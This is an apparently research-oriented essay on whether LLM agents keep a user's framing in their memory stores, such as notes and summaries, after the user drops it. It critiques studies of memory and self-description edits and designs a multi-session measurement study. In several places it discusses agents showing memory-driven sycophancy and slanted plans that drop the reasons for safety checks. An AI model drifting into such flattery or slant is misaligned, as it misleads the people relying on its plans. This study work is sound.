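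Some writers use "hysteresis" to mean something closer to stability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an index, proposed by McCants, in which high hysteresis is a good sign because it means the agent resists change. The index is the average distance between an agent's responses to the same test input at two different steps. A larger change in the responses gives a higher score, so the formula seems to contradict this interpretation. Figures for "hysteresis" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

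### What counts as the present condition

Whether an agent can show hysteresis depends on which conditions the comparison holds equal.

| Held equal | Can the path still matter? | What could carry the past |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's current stance | Yes | Message history, summaries, notes, files |
| Her stance and the agent's standing instructions | Yes | The same stores, apart from the instructions |
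| The information in the context, but not its order | Yes | The order |
| The whole input and the weights | No | Nothing |

The last row follows from the argument from identical inputs. The first row is still more than a play on words, because the same is true of iron. If we knew the alignment of every magnetic region in the bar, its history would explain nothing more. People still speak of hysteresis in iron because they control the field and not those regions. Similarly, the owner controls what she says today but may not know what is in the agent's notes.

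The third row has some experimental support. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) gave models the same task information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 54.2% of tasks when it got the full version, 50.0% when the clarified version came first, and fewer still when an ambiguous version came first. The paper describes this as an initial sign of path dependence rather than proof, because order effects can overlap with a model's tendency to favour recent text.

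Earlier training settings can also have lasting effects on a model's weights. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, using a setting called β that limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. One group trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01, and the other for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Both groups finished at the same setting, but the first had an average logic score of +0.29 and the second −0.12. Each group had only five runs, and the second also had twice as much training, so β may not be the whole cause. A third group with 400 steps at 0.01 would show how much the extra training contributed.

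An agent with fixed weights is most likely to show hysteresis if it adds to a store more readily than it removes from it. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21 also shows hysteresis. At 20 degrees, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. Suppose the agent saves "user wants lean releases" after a session full of complaints, but deletes the note only when the owner asks. In a week with one mild complaint, it will have the note only if an earlier session was full of complaints. This is plausible, because most of the saved views that Mao and colleagues tested remained in the notes even after the user had asked the agent to correct or delete them.

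### An edited self-description, restored

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam looks for hysteresis in agents that can edit their own self-description, a text the software loads before every task. The paper describes a "ratchet problem" in which the agent stores memories while the edited description is in force, so restoring the original description doesn't return its memory to the earlier state. In the red-tape case, the owner might add "cut red tape" to the agent's rule file, delete the line after six weeks, and find that the notes from those weeks still favor cutting red tape.

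In the first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini began with a description that told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam then replaced this with an edited version that told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. Under this version, the agent received five messages from users who wanted quick answers, and it decided whether to store them. In one, a user asked it to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

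The agent answered five workplace questions, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause or release a fix after only a quick test. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7. The table gives the average scores, and all the ratios except the published 0.68 are calculated from them.

| Condition | Decisive, caveat-free style | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
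|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Residual ratio | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | – |

By any of these measures, most of the shift remained. Tallam concludes that the agent's visible identity came back faster than its behaviour, and cites the drop in the last column, where the answers no longer fit the restored description.

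The results are fragile. With only five questions, changing one answer's score by one point moves the main ratio by 0.04. The edited description reached the top of the scale without any memory, so the test could not measure whether memory would have raised the score further. A single judge model scored the answers, and it saw the active self-description alongside each one, so it could notice a mismatch that might have affected its other scores.

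A larger problem is that the users never withdrew their wish for speed. After the restoration, the agent had a description that called for care and a memory of users who wanted quick answers. Its style score of 5.4 lies between the two extremes, as one would expect if it were trying to satisfy both. That may be reasonable if the new questions come from the same team, but the questions don't make clear whether they do.

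To show hysteresis, the experiment would need another agent that kept the original description throughout and received the same five messages. If that agent also scored 5.4, the memory of the users' wishes would explain the result, and the temporary change to the description would have made no difference. If it scored lower, the edited description had probably changed what the first agent stored. That would be a path effect, because both agents would have the same description and have received the same messages.

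### The pilot with a fixed memory

Tallam's second experiment, a pilot, used measures of text distance instead of a judge. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten questions about security operations three times under each of the same four conditions, for 240 responses in total. The figures are average embedding distances from the control responses.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
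|---|---|---|
| Edited description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |
| Published residual ratio | 0.784 | 0.796 |

This time the memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the test questions. This keeps the memory from steering the model towards a particular answer, but it also means the memory doesn't depend on the agent's history. In the last condition, the model received the original description and those 50 items. An agent with the same items whose description had never changed would receive the same input, so the pilot can't show hysteresis, however high the ratios are.

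The last condition does measure the effect of adding 50 short items to the context, which seem to have encouraged short answers. With the original description and the memory, GPT-4o-mini's responses averaged 575 characters, little more than a third the length of its control responses. The pilot had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory.

The test for success was also too easy to pass. Tallam had decided beforehand to count the result as a success if the lower end of the ratio's 95% interval exceeded 0.30 in both models. For embedding distance, the lower ends were 0.719 and 0.744. But because the pilot had no noise floor, chance variation would have put the ratio close to 1 even if neither the description nor the memory had affected the answers.

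A larger planned study would collect 2,700 responses from three models. It adds one condition that restores the description and clears the memory, and another that fills the context with neutral text of the same length. Tallam notes that restoring the description and clearing the memory gives the model the same input as the control, so any distance between the two is sampling noise. To test for hysteresis, the study would divide the distance with the memory by the distance without it. If the distance without the memory is near zero, the ratio could be very large even if the memory had little effect.

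The neutral text is more useful because it will show whether adding any text at all moves the answers as much as adding the memory does. But if the memory is again a fixed text, the study still won't test whether the path matters. The paper's May 2026 version contains only the plan, and no results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

### Loops that researchers have measured

Physicists test for hysteresis by raising a condition in steps and then lowering it again. If the system behaves differently at the same level on the way up and down, the two curves form a loop. Wu and Huang (2026) applied this test in *CrystalMem* to the amount of memory an agent may keep. They cut the allowance from 100% to 75%, 50% and 25%, then restored it in the same steps, and measured the agent's performance at each stage.

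The four existing types of memory system that Wu and Huang tested recovered only 71% to 89% of their original performance once the full allowance was back. The systems had deleted or compressed entries as the allowance shrank, and restoring the space didn't bring the lost material back. Wu and Huang measured the loop as the average gap between the two curves divided by the starting performance. It was 0.086 to 0.207 for the existing systems and 0.010 for their own, which keeps enough of each entry to rebuild it later.

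They also report the residual deficit, which is how far performance remained below its starting level at the end. It was 17.5 percentage points for a system that dropped the least recently used entries and 1.1 points for their own. The deficit is calculated from only the first and last measurements, while the loop uses all seven. Because the comparison was with the agent's own starting level, and not with an agent that kept its full allowance throughout, the deficit would also include the effect of anything else that changed over the seven stages.

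This loop concerns lost information, which is nearly the opposite of an absorbed framing, where the problem is that old material stays. The loop is also close to a one-way shift, because a deleted entry returns only if the agent comes across the same information again. The method still carries over well to absorbed framings.

A hysteresis loop is harder to interpret when plotted against time. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) gave an agent a numerical mood that software updated after each turn and fed back into the prompt. Over 25 turns, the conversation became hostile and then conciliatory. The area between the curves for the mood's fall and recovery was 4.36 in the simplest version and 21.19 in the version with the most inertia.

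In the simplest version, the mood was just the tone of the previous turn, so a delay of one turn was enough to give a sizeable "hysteresis" score. The area would also depend on the conversation, since the tone at a given point of the recovery may not match the tone at the corresponding point of the fall. The agent with no stored mood scored zero by construction, so testing it couldn't reveal this problem. Comparing answers at equal strength of input avoids it.

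### A loop test for a framing

No published experiment seems to have run such a loop with a framing. In the red-tape case, a simulated owner could send seven blocks of ten messages about releases, with 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3 and then 0 of the messages in each block complaining about the checks. After each block, the researcher would make 100 copies of the conversation, ask for the colleague's plan once in each copy, and then continue the original.

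The figures below are invented and show the share of plans that give no reason for the rollback test.

| Complaints in the latest ten messages | On the way up | On the way down | Gap | Gap in a neutral conversation of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 20% | 38% | 18 points | 3 points |
| 6 | 40% | 52% | 12 points | 1 point |
| 9 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

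The residue is the gap in the first row, and the residual ratio is 15/50 = 0.30. The area of the loop uses all the rows. The usual method, also used by Wu and Huang, joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives the two end rows half the weight of the others:

average gap = (½ × 15 + 18 + 12 + ½ × 0) / 3 = 12.5 points

Dividing this by the full shift of 50 points gives a loop score of 0.25. Wu and Huang divide by the starting level instead, which works for performance because it starts high. Here the starting level is only 10%, so their method would give a score of 1.25, and the score would be even higher if the clean agent wrote fewer faulty plans.

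The loop score also varies less by chance than the residue alone. With 100 plans at each point, the margin of error is about 10 points either way for the residue and about 6 for the average gap. These margins cover only variation between plans from one scripted conversation, so the study should repeat the loop with several simulated owners.

Wu and Huang write that the area is zero exactly when the two curves coincide, but if the curves cross, the areas on either side of the crossing can also cancel out. An agent might keep the framing at six complaints and overcorrect at none, yet have a loop score close to zero. Results should therefore include the signed gap at each strength, which would reveal this.

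#### Length

The conversation is longer on the way down. At the second block with no complaints, the agent has read 70 messages, compared with 10 at the first. The last column of the table controls for this with an owner who sends just as many messages but never complains. In the invented case, length alone accounts for an average gap of 2 points, and subtracting it leaves a gap of 10.5 points and a loop score of 0.21. We can't assume that length explains everything, because Li and colleagues found that the effects of a model's earlier replies remained after they controlled for length. But the correction for length has to be measured on the same model and task.

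#### Recency

As the messages become less angry, the angriest ones are still only a block or two back, and recent turns matter most. Simhi and colleagues found that the latest answer had much more influence than those two or three turns back. The researcher should therefore use the same ten messages at a given strength on the way up and on the way down, so that the latest block differs only in the agent's replies.

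The researcher should also vary how long the owner stays at each strength, for example 10, 50 or 200 messages. If the gap shrinks towards zero with longer stays, the agent is only slow to adjust, but if it levels off above zero, the answers depend on the path in the strict sense. The researcher has to lengthen the neutral conversations by the same amount to distinguish fading from the effects of length.

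#### The number of complaints

The agent has also read more complaints on the way down. It has read three when it first reaches the three-complaint block and 27 when it returns to that block. An agent whose answers depended only on the total number of complaints it had read, and not on their order, would therefore also produce a loop.

Running the loop in reverse separates the two explanations. The owner starts with nine complaints in ten messages, goes down to none and returns to nine. The way up now comes second, when the running total of complaints is higher. If that total determines the answers, more plans will omit the reason on the way up. If the agent lags behind the owner's stance, more will omit it on the way down, as in the original loop.

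#### Finding where the path is stored

Running the loop in two versions can also show which store carries the framing. In the first, every block opens a new session, so only saved notes connect it to earlier blocks. In the second, the agent can't save notes, and only the message history carries over. If the gap appears only in the first version, the notes are the cause, and the researcher can check whether the agent wrote them when there were nine complaints and left them unchanged when there were none. The researcher can also clear every store before each block. If a gap larger than sampling noise remains, the clearing missed something.

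#### Going past neutral

After the last block, the owner could go past neutral and start praising the checks, with one remark in ten messages, then two, and so on, until the share of plans without a reason is back at 10%. The amount of praise needed, such as "four remarks in favour of the checks in every ten messages", would be a practical measure of how firmly the framing has taken hold. It corresponds to the reverse field needed to remove the magnetism from iron. She would then have to return to neutral as well, because the agent may have absorbed the praise. If no amount of praise restores the missing reason, the shift is one-way, and the researcher should look for something the agent has lost.

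## Does the framing fade over sessions, and what study would show it?

Suppose the software owner stops complaining about red tape and works with the agent for another thirty sessions, and nobody clears the agent's memory or corrects it. Whether her framing fades depends on how her old remarks, or notes about them, reach each new session. The framing's influence should therefore change differently from session to session with each kind of memory store.

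### The curve each store predicts

If the software loads the note "user wants lean releases" in full at the start of every session, the thirtieth session begins with the same line as the first, so the residual ratio should stay level. Mao and colleagues say the failure in their benchmark lasts "as long as the note is kept", and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another test of sycophancy caused by memory, warns that one memory can shape responses in session after session. But Mao and colleagues tested only one later session, so their results can't show whether the effect stays level.

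A framing's effect can also stay steady across sessions and then end abruptly. In OpenClaw, a complaint recorded only in the daily notes would keep its full effect for the two days that the notes load automatically, then lose it unless the background process had moved the complaint to the long-term file.

When an agent finds notes by similarity search, whether it retrieves an old note depends on what other notes are stored. Suppose the search returns the five notes closest to the request, and each new note about releases has a 10% chance of being a closer match than the old one. The old note drops out once five newer ones match more closely. The chance that the search still returns it barely changes at first and then falls, from 99.8% after 10 new release notes to 82% after 30, 43% after 50 and 2% after 100.

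Notes about the office lease hardly compete with a note about releases for retrieval. After thirty sessions on the lease, the framing may seem to have gone because no request has retrieved the release note, but a request for a release plan brings it back, and its effect may then be strong. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a task closely resembles one in a retrieved record, the agent often produces a very similar output. They also found that errors in stored records compound over time. If the agent saves its own slanted release plans as examples, the framing could even get stronger over sessions.

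Similarity search can be erratic when notes are nearly alike. In Zahn and Chana's example, two statements about the same drug's effect on different proteins have almost identical embeddings, although only one answers the question. "User wants lean releases" and "user values thorough release checks" could be just as hard to separate, so the wording of a request might determine which note the agent reads.

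A summary that the agent keeps rewriting gives a third curve. If a sentence survives each rewrite with probability q, it survives k rewrites with probability q^k. For q = 0.9, the half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 rewrites. For q = 0.8 it is 3.1 rewrites, and for q = 0.99 it is 69. An agent that compacts its history three times per session reaches 6.6 rewrites in about 2.2 sessions.

The smooth curve is an average over many agents. In any one agent, the sentence is either still in the summary or gone. A residual ratio of 0.5 might therefore mean that half the agents keep the framing at full strength and the other half have lost it, so a study should plot individual agents as well as the average.

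Some memory systems are designed to forget. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compaction, mentions MemoryBank, which lets memories decay along a curve borrowed from research on human forgetting. A half-life measured in such a system would partly reflect a setting its developers chose.

### Half-life and floor

A single formula can describe both a level curve and an exponential fall:

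R(k) = c + (R0 − c)e^(−λk)

R(k) is the residual ratio after k sessions, and R0 is its value in the first new session after the exposure ends. The curve settles at the floor c, and the rest fades at rate λ, with a half-life of ln 2/λ. If c = R0, the curve is flat. If c = 0 and the agent rewrites its summary once per session, the formula becomes R0 × q^k, with λ = −ln q. The formula doesn't fit the retrieved note, whose curve starts flat and falls later.

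These two invented agents both start at 0.80.

| Sessions since exposure | Agent A: half-life of 10 sessions, no floor | Agent B: half-life of 1 session, floor of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.40 |

A study that stopped after three sessions would make Agent B look better at recovering. But Agent A's ratios, added up over all future sessions, come to the equivalent of only about 12 sessions at full strength. Agent B passes that total after 28 sessions, and its total keeps rising. If the floor is zero, the owner can wait for the framing to fade and use the half-life to estimate how long that will take. If the floor is 0.40, waiting won't remove the framing, and somebody has to find the store that sustains it.

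A framing can stop fading before it disappears if it is stored in text that nothing rewrites, such as an always-loaded note or an old template. It could also persist because of the way agents generalise. *Use and Disuse* (2026) traces two memories of an agent in a simulated household. A lesson about using a desk lamp gained support from later tasks and survived in a more general form. A single episode with a remote control shrank to an entry in a list and then disappeared. If the owner's complaints follow the same pattern, the agent would lose the memory of each occasion first and keep "prefers lean releases". These are two selected cases from one run, so they suggest a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

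### How long sentences survive rewriting

Measured survival rates don't fit a constant q. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. The rules appeared only in the first message, so after compaction they remained only if the summary repeated them. A judge model counted how many were missing from each summary. The last column shows the values expected if q stayed the same as in the first compaction.

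| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share surviving | Share predicted by a constant q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | about 0% |

The first summary lost nearly a third of the rules, but later ones lost rules much more slowly. Between the first and tenth compactions, the survival rate per rewrite works out at about 93%. One likely reason is that models differ widely. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The mix of models may also change along the curve, since only runs with many compactions contribute to the later figures, and few runs reached the thirtieth.

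A mixture of this kind can look like a floor. Suppose half of all sentences survive each rewrite with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.6. On average, 80% of sentences survive one rewrite, 46% survive ten and 37% survive thirty. The curve seems to level off, although every sentence would eventually disappear. To tell a floor from a mixture, a researcher has to follow individual sentences and fit each model separately.

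Zahn and Chana's figures show a different pattern. Of the constraints still present at the start of each round, 91% remained after the first, 68% after the second and 74% after the third, so the first round removed the smallest share. The studies' tasks and models differ too much to say why the patterns differ.

How long a framing survives also depends on what kind of statement it is. Salle and colleagues took 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% overall, but they lost only 6.2% of feature requirements, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. If these rates stayed constant, half of the feature requirements would be lost after about 11 rewrites, and half of the instructions about how to work after about 1.6. "Say what each check protects against" is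 an instruction about how to work, so the owner's correction could be short-lived. "Prefers lean releases" is harder to classify, because it could describe either the product or the way the agent should work.

The q^k model covers only loss, but rewriting can also add material. *BioMem* (2026) tested A-MEM, a memory system whose notes change as new ones arrive, on six biomedical tasks. The share of notes with content that their source records didn't support rose from 12% to 44% in one task and from 16% to 35% in another, but stayed below 2% in two others. A sentence can therefore survive rewriting and become stronger, so a study should record its wording at each step as well as whether it is still there.

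The survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts that errors grow faster and faster with repeated summarising, but its own small experiment doesn't clearly show this. Qwen2.5-1.5B read a long document containing twelve facts and repeatedly replaced its working memory with a summary. It recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and recalled the fewest when it summarised most often. When it could search an archive of the original text, it recalled about 95% however often it summarised. The survey notes that existing benchmarks don't measure how losses build up over many rounds of summarising.

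### What researchers have measured over time

No published study seems to have measured a decay curve for a framing over many sessions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* came closest, testing how a user profile loses influence within one long conversation. Fourteen models answered 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, and a judge model counted the replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. The researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user either directly before the message or about 32,000 tokens of conversation earlier.

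| Text between profile and message | Effect of the profile, percentage points | Share of the original effect | Total change from no profile and no conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6.97 | 1.00 | +6.97 |
| Mathematics, science and coding questions | +3.87 | 0.56 | +2.42 |
| Conversation with the same user | +1.82 | 0.26 | +3.53 |

The profile's effect clearly shrank, by 3.1 points in the second row and 5.2 in the third, and neither 95% interval comes close to zero. The cause is less clear, since the intervening text may dilute the profile or the user's conversation may already supply the same information. In a separate regression, the terms for these two explanations have intervals that include no effect. Repeated information can't be the whole explanation, because a conversation with a deliberately dissimilar person also reduced the profile's effect, to 2.8 points.

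The last column shows that a smaller effect of the profile doesn't necessarily mean less influence from the user. Even without a profile, the user's own conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 points, so the total was higher after that conversation than after the technical questions. In the red-tape case, a note could matter less because the owner's recent messages already contain the same framing.

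Two measurements also aren't enough to determine how the effect fades. If it decays toward zero, the results on the technical questions imply a half-life of about 38,000 tokens, and the effect would be about 2.1 points after another 32,000 tokens, but if it levels off just below 3.87 points, it would barely fall any further. The profile stayed in the context throughout. If the software reloads it at the start of each session, its effect may fade during a long session and return in the next, so a multi-session study should ask its questions at the same point in every session.

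The average hides large differences between models. The profile's initial effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A 0.3-point shift is so small that any fading would be hard to measure.

BeliefShift covers many sessions, but it doesn't measure how long an agent keeps a framing. Myakala and colleagues built 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions, with simulated gaps of at least a day, and asked seven older models to predict the user's current beliefs. The benchmark has no clean agent for comparison, and it pools scores across sessions, so it doesn't show change over time. Its drift score is also a poor measure of residue. In sessions without new evidence, the score compares the direction the model's prediction moves with the direction the user's belief moves. If the user's belief doesn't move, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does.

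*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) comes closer in design. It makes the right comparison, between agents with and without memory in each of 20 sessions. But the user's preferences stay in force throughout, and the outcomes are task success, conversation length and the user's effort. The curves show how the benefit of memory develops, but they can't show whether a preference's effect fades after it is withdrawn.

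### A design for a multi-session study

A study of framings could begin with ten exposure sessions in which a scripted owner works on releases with one agent and complains about the checks in a fixed share of her messages. A second agent gets the same sessions without the complaints and provides the clean baseline at every later point. The researcher takes the "during" measurement in the last exposure session.

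The average shift must be large enough to divide by, but the researcher shouldn't discard individual runs with a small shift. Runs selected for a large shift include some that scored high by chance, and these would tend to score lower next time. The study would then show a decline even if the framing hadn't faded.

After the exposure, the researcher copies each agent into five arms. In the first, the software loads the saved notes in full. In the second, the agent can retrieve those notes only by similarity search. The third carries over a summary that the agent rewrites after every session, the fourth only the working files, and the fifth nothing.

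Each agent then works through filler sessions, and the researcher measures its answers after 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 of them, where 0 means the first new session after the exposure. The short gaps show an early drop in the framing's effect, and the long ones show where it levels off. If the memory system uses dates, the simulated date has to advance between sessions, or thirty sessions run in an afternoon would leave no time for forgetting.

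Three kinds of filler would answer different questions:

- Unrelated work, such as the office lease, shows whether the framing fades when nothing competes with it.
- Neutral release work adds notes that compete with the old one in a search.
- Counter-framed release work, in which the owner calls the checks a safety net, shows whether the old framing gives way and whether the agent overshoots.

The clean agents need the same filler, because filler can change answers by itself. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the technical questions alone lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points.

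In the arm with the rewritten summary, the number of rewrites and the amount of new material grow together, so that arm alone can't separate their effects. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares agents that consolidate all their experience in one update with agents that update their memory after each problem. A framing study could make a similar comparison by having some agents summarise all thirty filler sessions at once. If the framing disappears from their summaries too, the volume of new material is enough to displace it. If it disappears only from the summaries that agents rewrote thirty times, repeated rewriting is the cause.

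#### Asking without leaving a trace

Testing separate copies of the agent matters even more across sessions than in a single conversation, because the agent may save a test question and its answer for later sessions. At each gap, the researcher should freeze the agent, copy it with everything it has stored, ask each copy one question and then delete the copies.

The copies have to include the search index and any history on the provider's servers. A researcher can copy all of this for an open-source agent that runs locally, but usually can't duplicate an account with a commercial assistant. Testing a commercial assistant would then require a separate account for each gap, which costs more and makes the comparison noisier.

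The researcher should also log the exact context behind each answer. The residual ratio could fall because the note no longer reaches the context or because the model gives it less weight, and the logs are needed to distinguish the two.

#### Keeping the owner from renewing the framing

A real owner would probably mention red tape again. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people took part in a study of 50 controversial topics, and some of them debated a chatbot that had its own position. The people hardly changed their minds, but the chatbot's position moved towards theirs, and it moved further when the chatbot had personal information about them. Turns in which people told personal stories were the most likely to produce a change. An owner could renew the framing without saying "red tape", for example by describing a launch she missed because of a security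 review.

Real users also change how they write. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used a companion agent for two weeks. Their opening messages got about 3.4% shorter each day, which could change an agent's answers regardless of what it remembers. In *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025), many participants left a pilot study early, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

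A scripted owner avoids these problems. Her messages should be complete tasks that make sense whatever the agent replied before, and someone who knows the framing should check the filler for traces of it. The agent may still bring up red tape itself. The researcher should count such replies but leave them in place, because they are one way a framing could persist.

The script also leaves out the feedback of ordinary use, where an owner might praise a slanted plan, so the measured persistence is probably too low. The study could add an arm with one complaint in every tenth filler session. If each complaint restored the full effect and the half-life were ten sessions, the framing would never fall below half its strength.

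### How many histories the study needs

A history is one complete run of the exposure and filler sessions, with its own random seed. Plans that copies of one agent write at the same gap aren't independent, because they draw on the same notes. If the agent happened to save "user wants lean releases", the note may affect all of them. The number of independent plans to which m plans from one history are equivalent is

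m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between plans from the same history. With 20 plans and a ρ of 0.3, the result is about 3.

Suppose 10% of clean plans give no reason for the rollback test, and the researcher wants to detect a rate of 20% after thirty sessions. If the full shift is 50 points, this 10-point increase is a residual ratio of 0.20. The table uses a ρ of 0.3, an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% significance level.

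| Plans per history | Histories in each condition | Plans in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 87 | 435 |
| 20 | 66 | 1,320 |
| 100 | 61 | 6,100 |

Going from 20 to 100 plans per history reduces the number of histories needed by only five. Long histories take much more compute than single plans, so about 20 plans per history is a sensible choice. Detecting a residue of 5 points would take about 230 histories in each condition. A pilot should estimate ρ first, since 0.3 is only a guess.

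The analysis has to treat each history as a unit, resampling whole histories and keeping each one's five gaps together. *From Preference Data to Personalization* treated its test messages similarly, averaging the differences across models for each message and then resampling whole messages 10,000 times to get its intervals. The framing study should also use several scripts, because 66 runs of one script show only how agents respond to that script.

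The full design has 66 exposed and 66 clean histories, five arms and three fillers, so it needs almost 60,000 filler sessions per model. A first study could cut that to about 12,000 by using only the loaded note, the rewritten summary and the cleared agent, with neutral release work as the only filler.

### Pre-registration and results that would refute the predictions

Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis before collecting the data. It matters here because five arms, three fillers and five gaps allow 75 comparisons, and about four of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The researcher should name one main comparison, such as the residue after thirty sessions in the arm with the loaded note, and correct the rest for multiple testing. The plan should also state the smallest shift for which a ratio will be calculated, the largest floor that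 still counts as recovery, and how failed runs will be handled.

The researcher can test the curve by fitting it to the first four gaps and predicting the fifth. Its prediction should be more accurate than the simple guess that nothing changes after the tenth session. The regression in *From Preference Data to Personalization* shows why such a comparison is useful. Its average error on unseen conditions was 1.99 percentage points, only 0.18 points lower than the error from copying the most similar known condition (2.17).

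| What the agent keeps | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Note loaded in full | The residue stays level | The residue falls although the logs show the same note in every context |
| Note found by search | The residue falls as release notes accumulate, and returns when a request retrieves the note | Unrelated filler reduces it as fast as release work, or the note returns to the context without any effect |
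| Rewritten summary | The share of agents with the sentence falls as q^k | The survival rate per rewrite changes steadily with k for the same model and sentence |
| Working files | No effect until the agent opens the file | Answers shift in runs where the agent never opened it |
| Nothing | No residue at any gap | A residue above the noise floor |

A result in the last column can occur even when the store behaves as predicted. If the effect of a loaded note falls while its text stays the same, other notes loaded with it may be diluting that effect. The researcher could test this by removing the newer notes from some of the copies. If the effect returns, the framing was still there and the newer notes were masking it.
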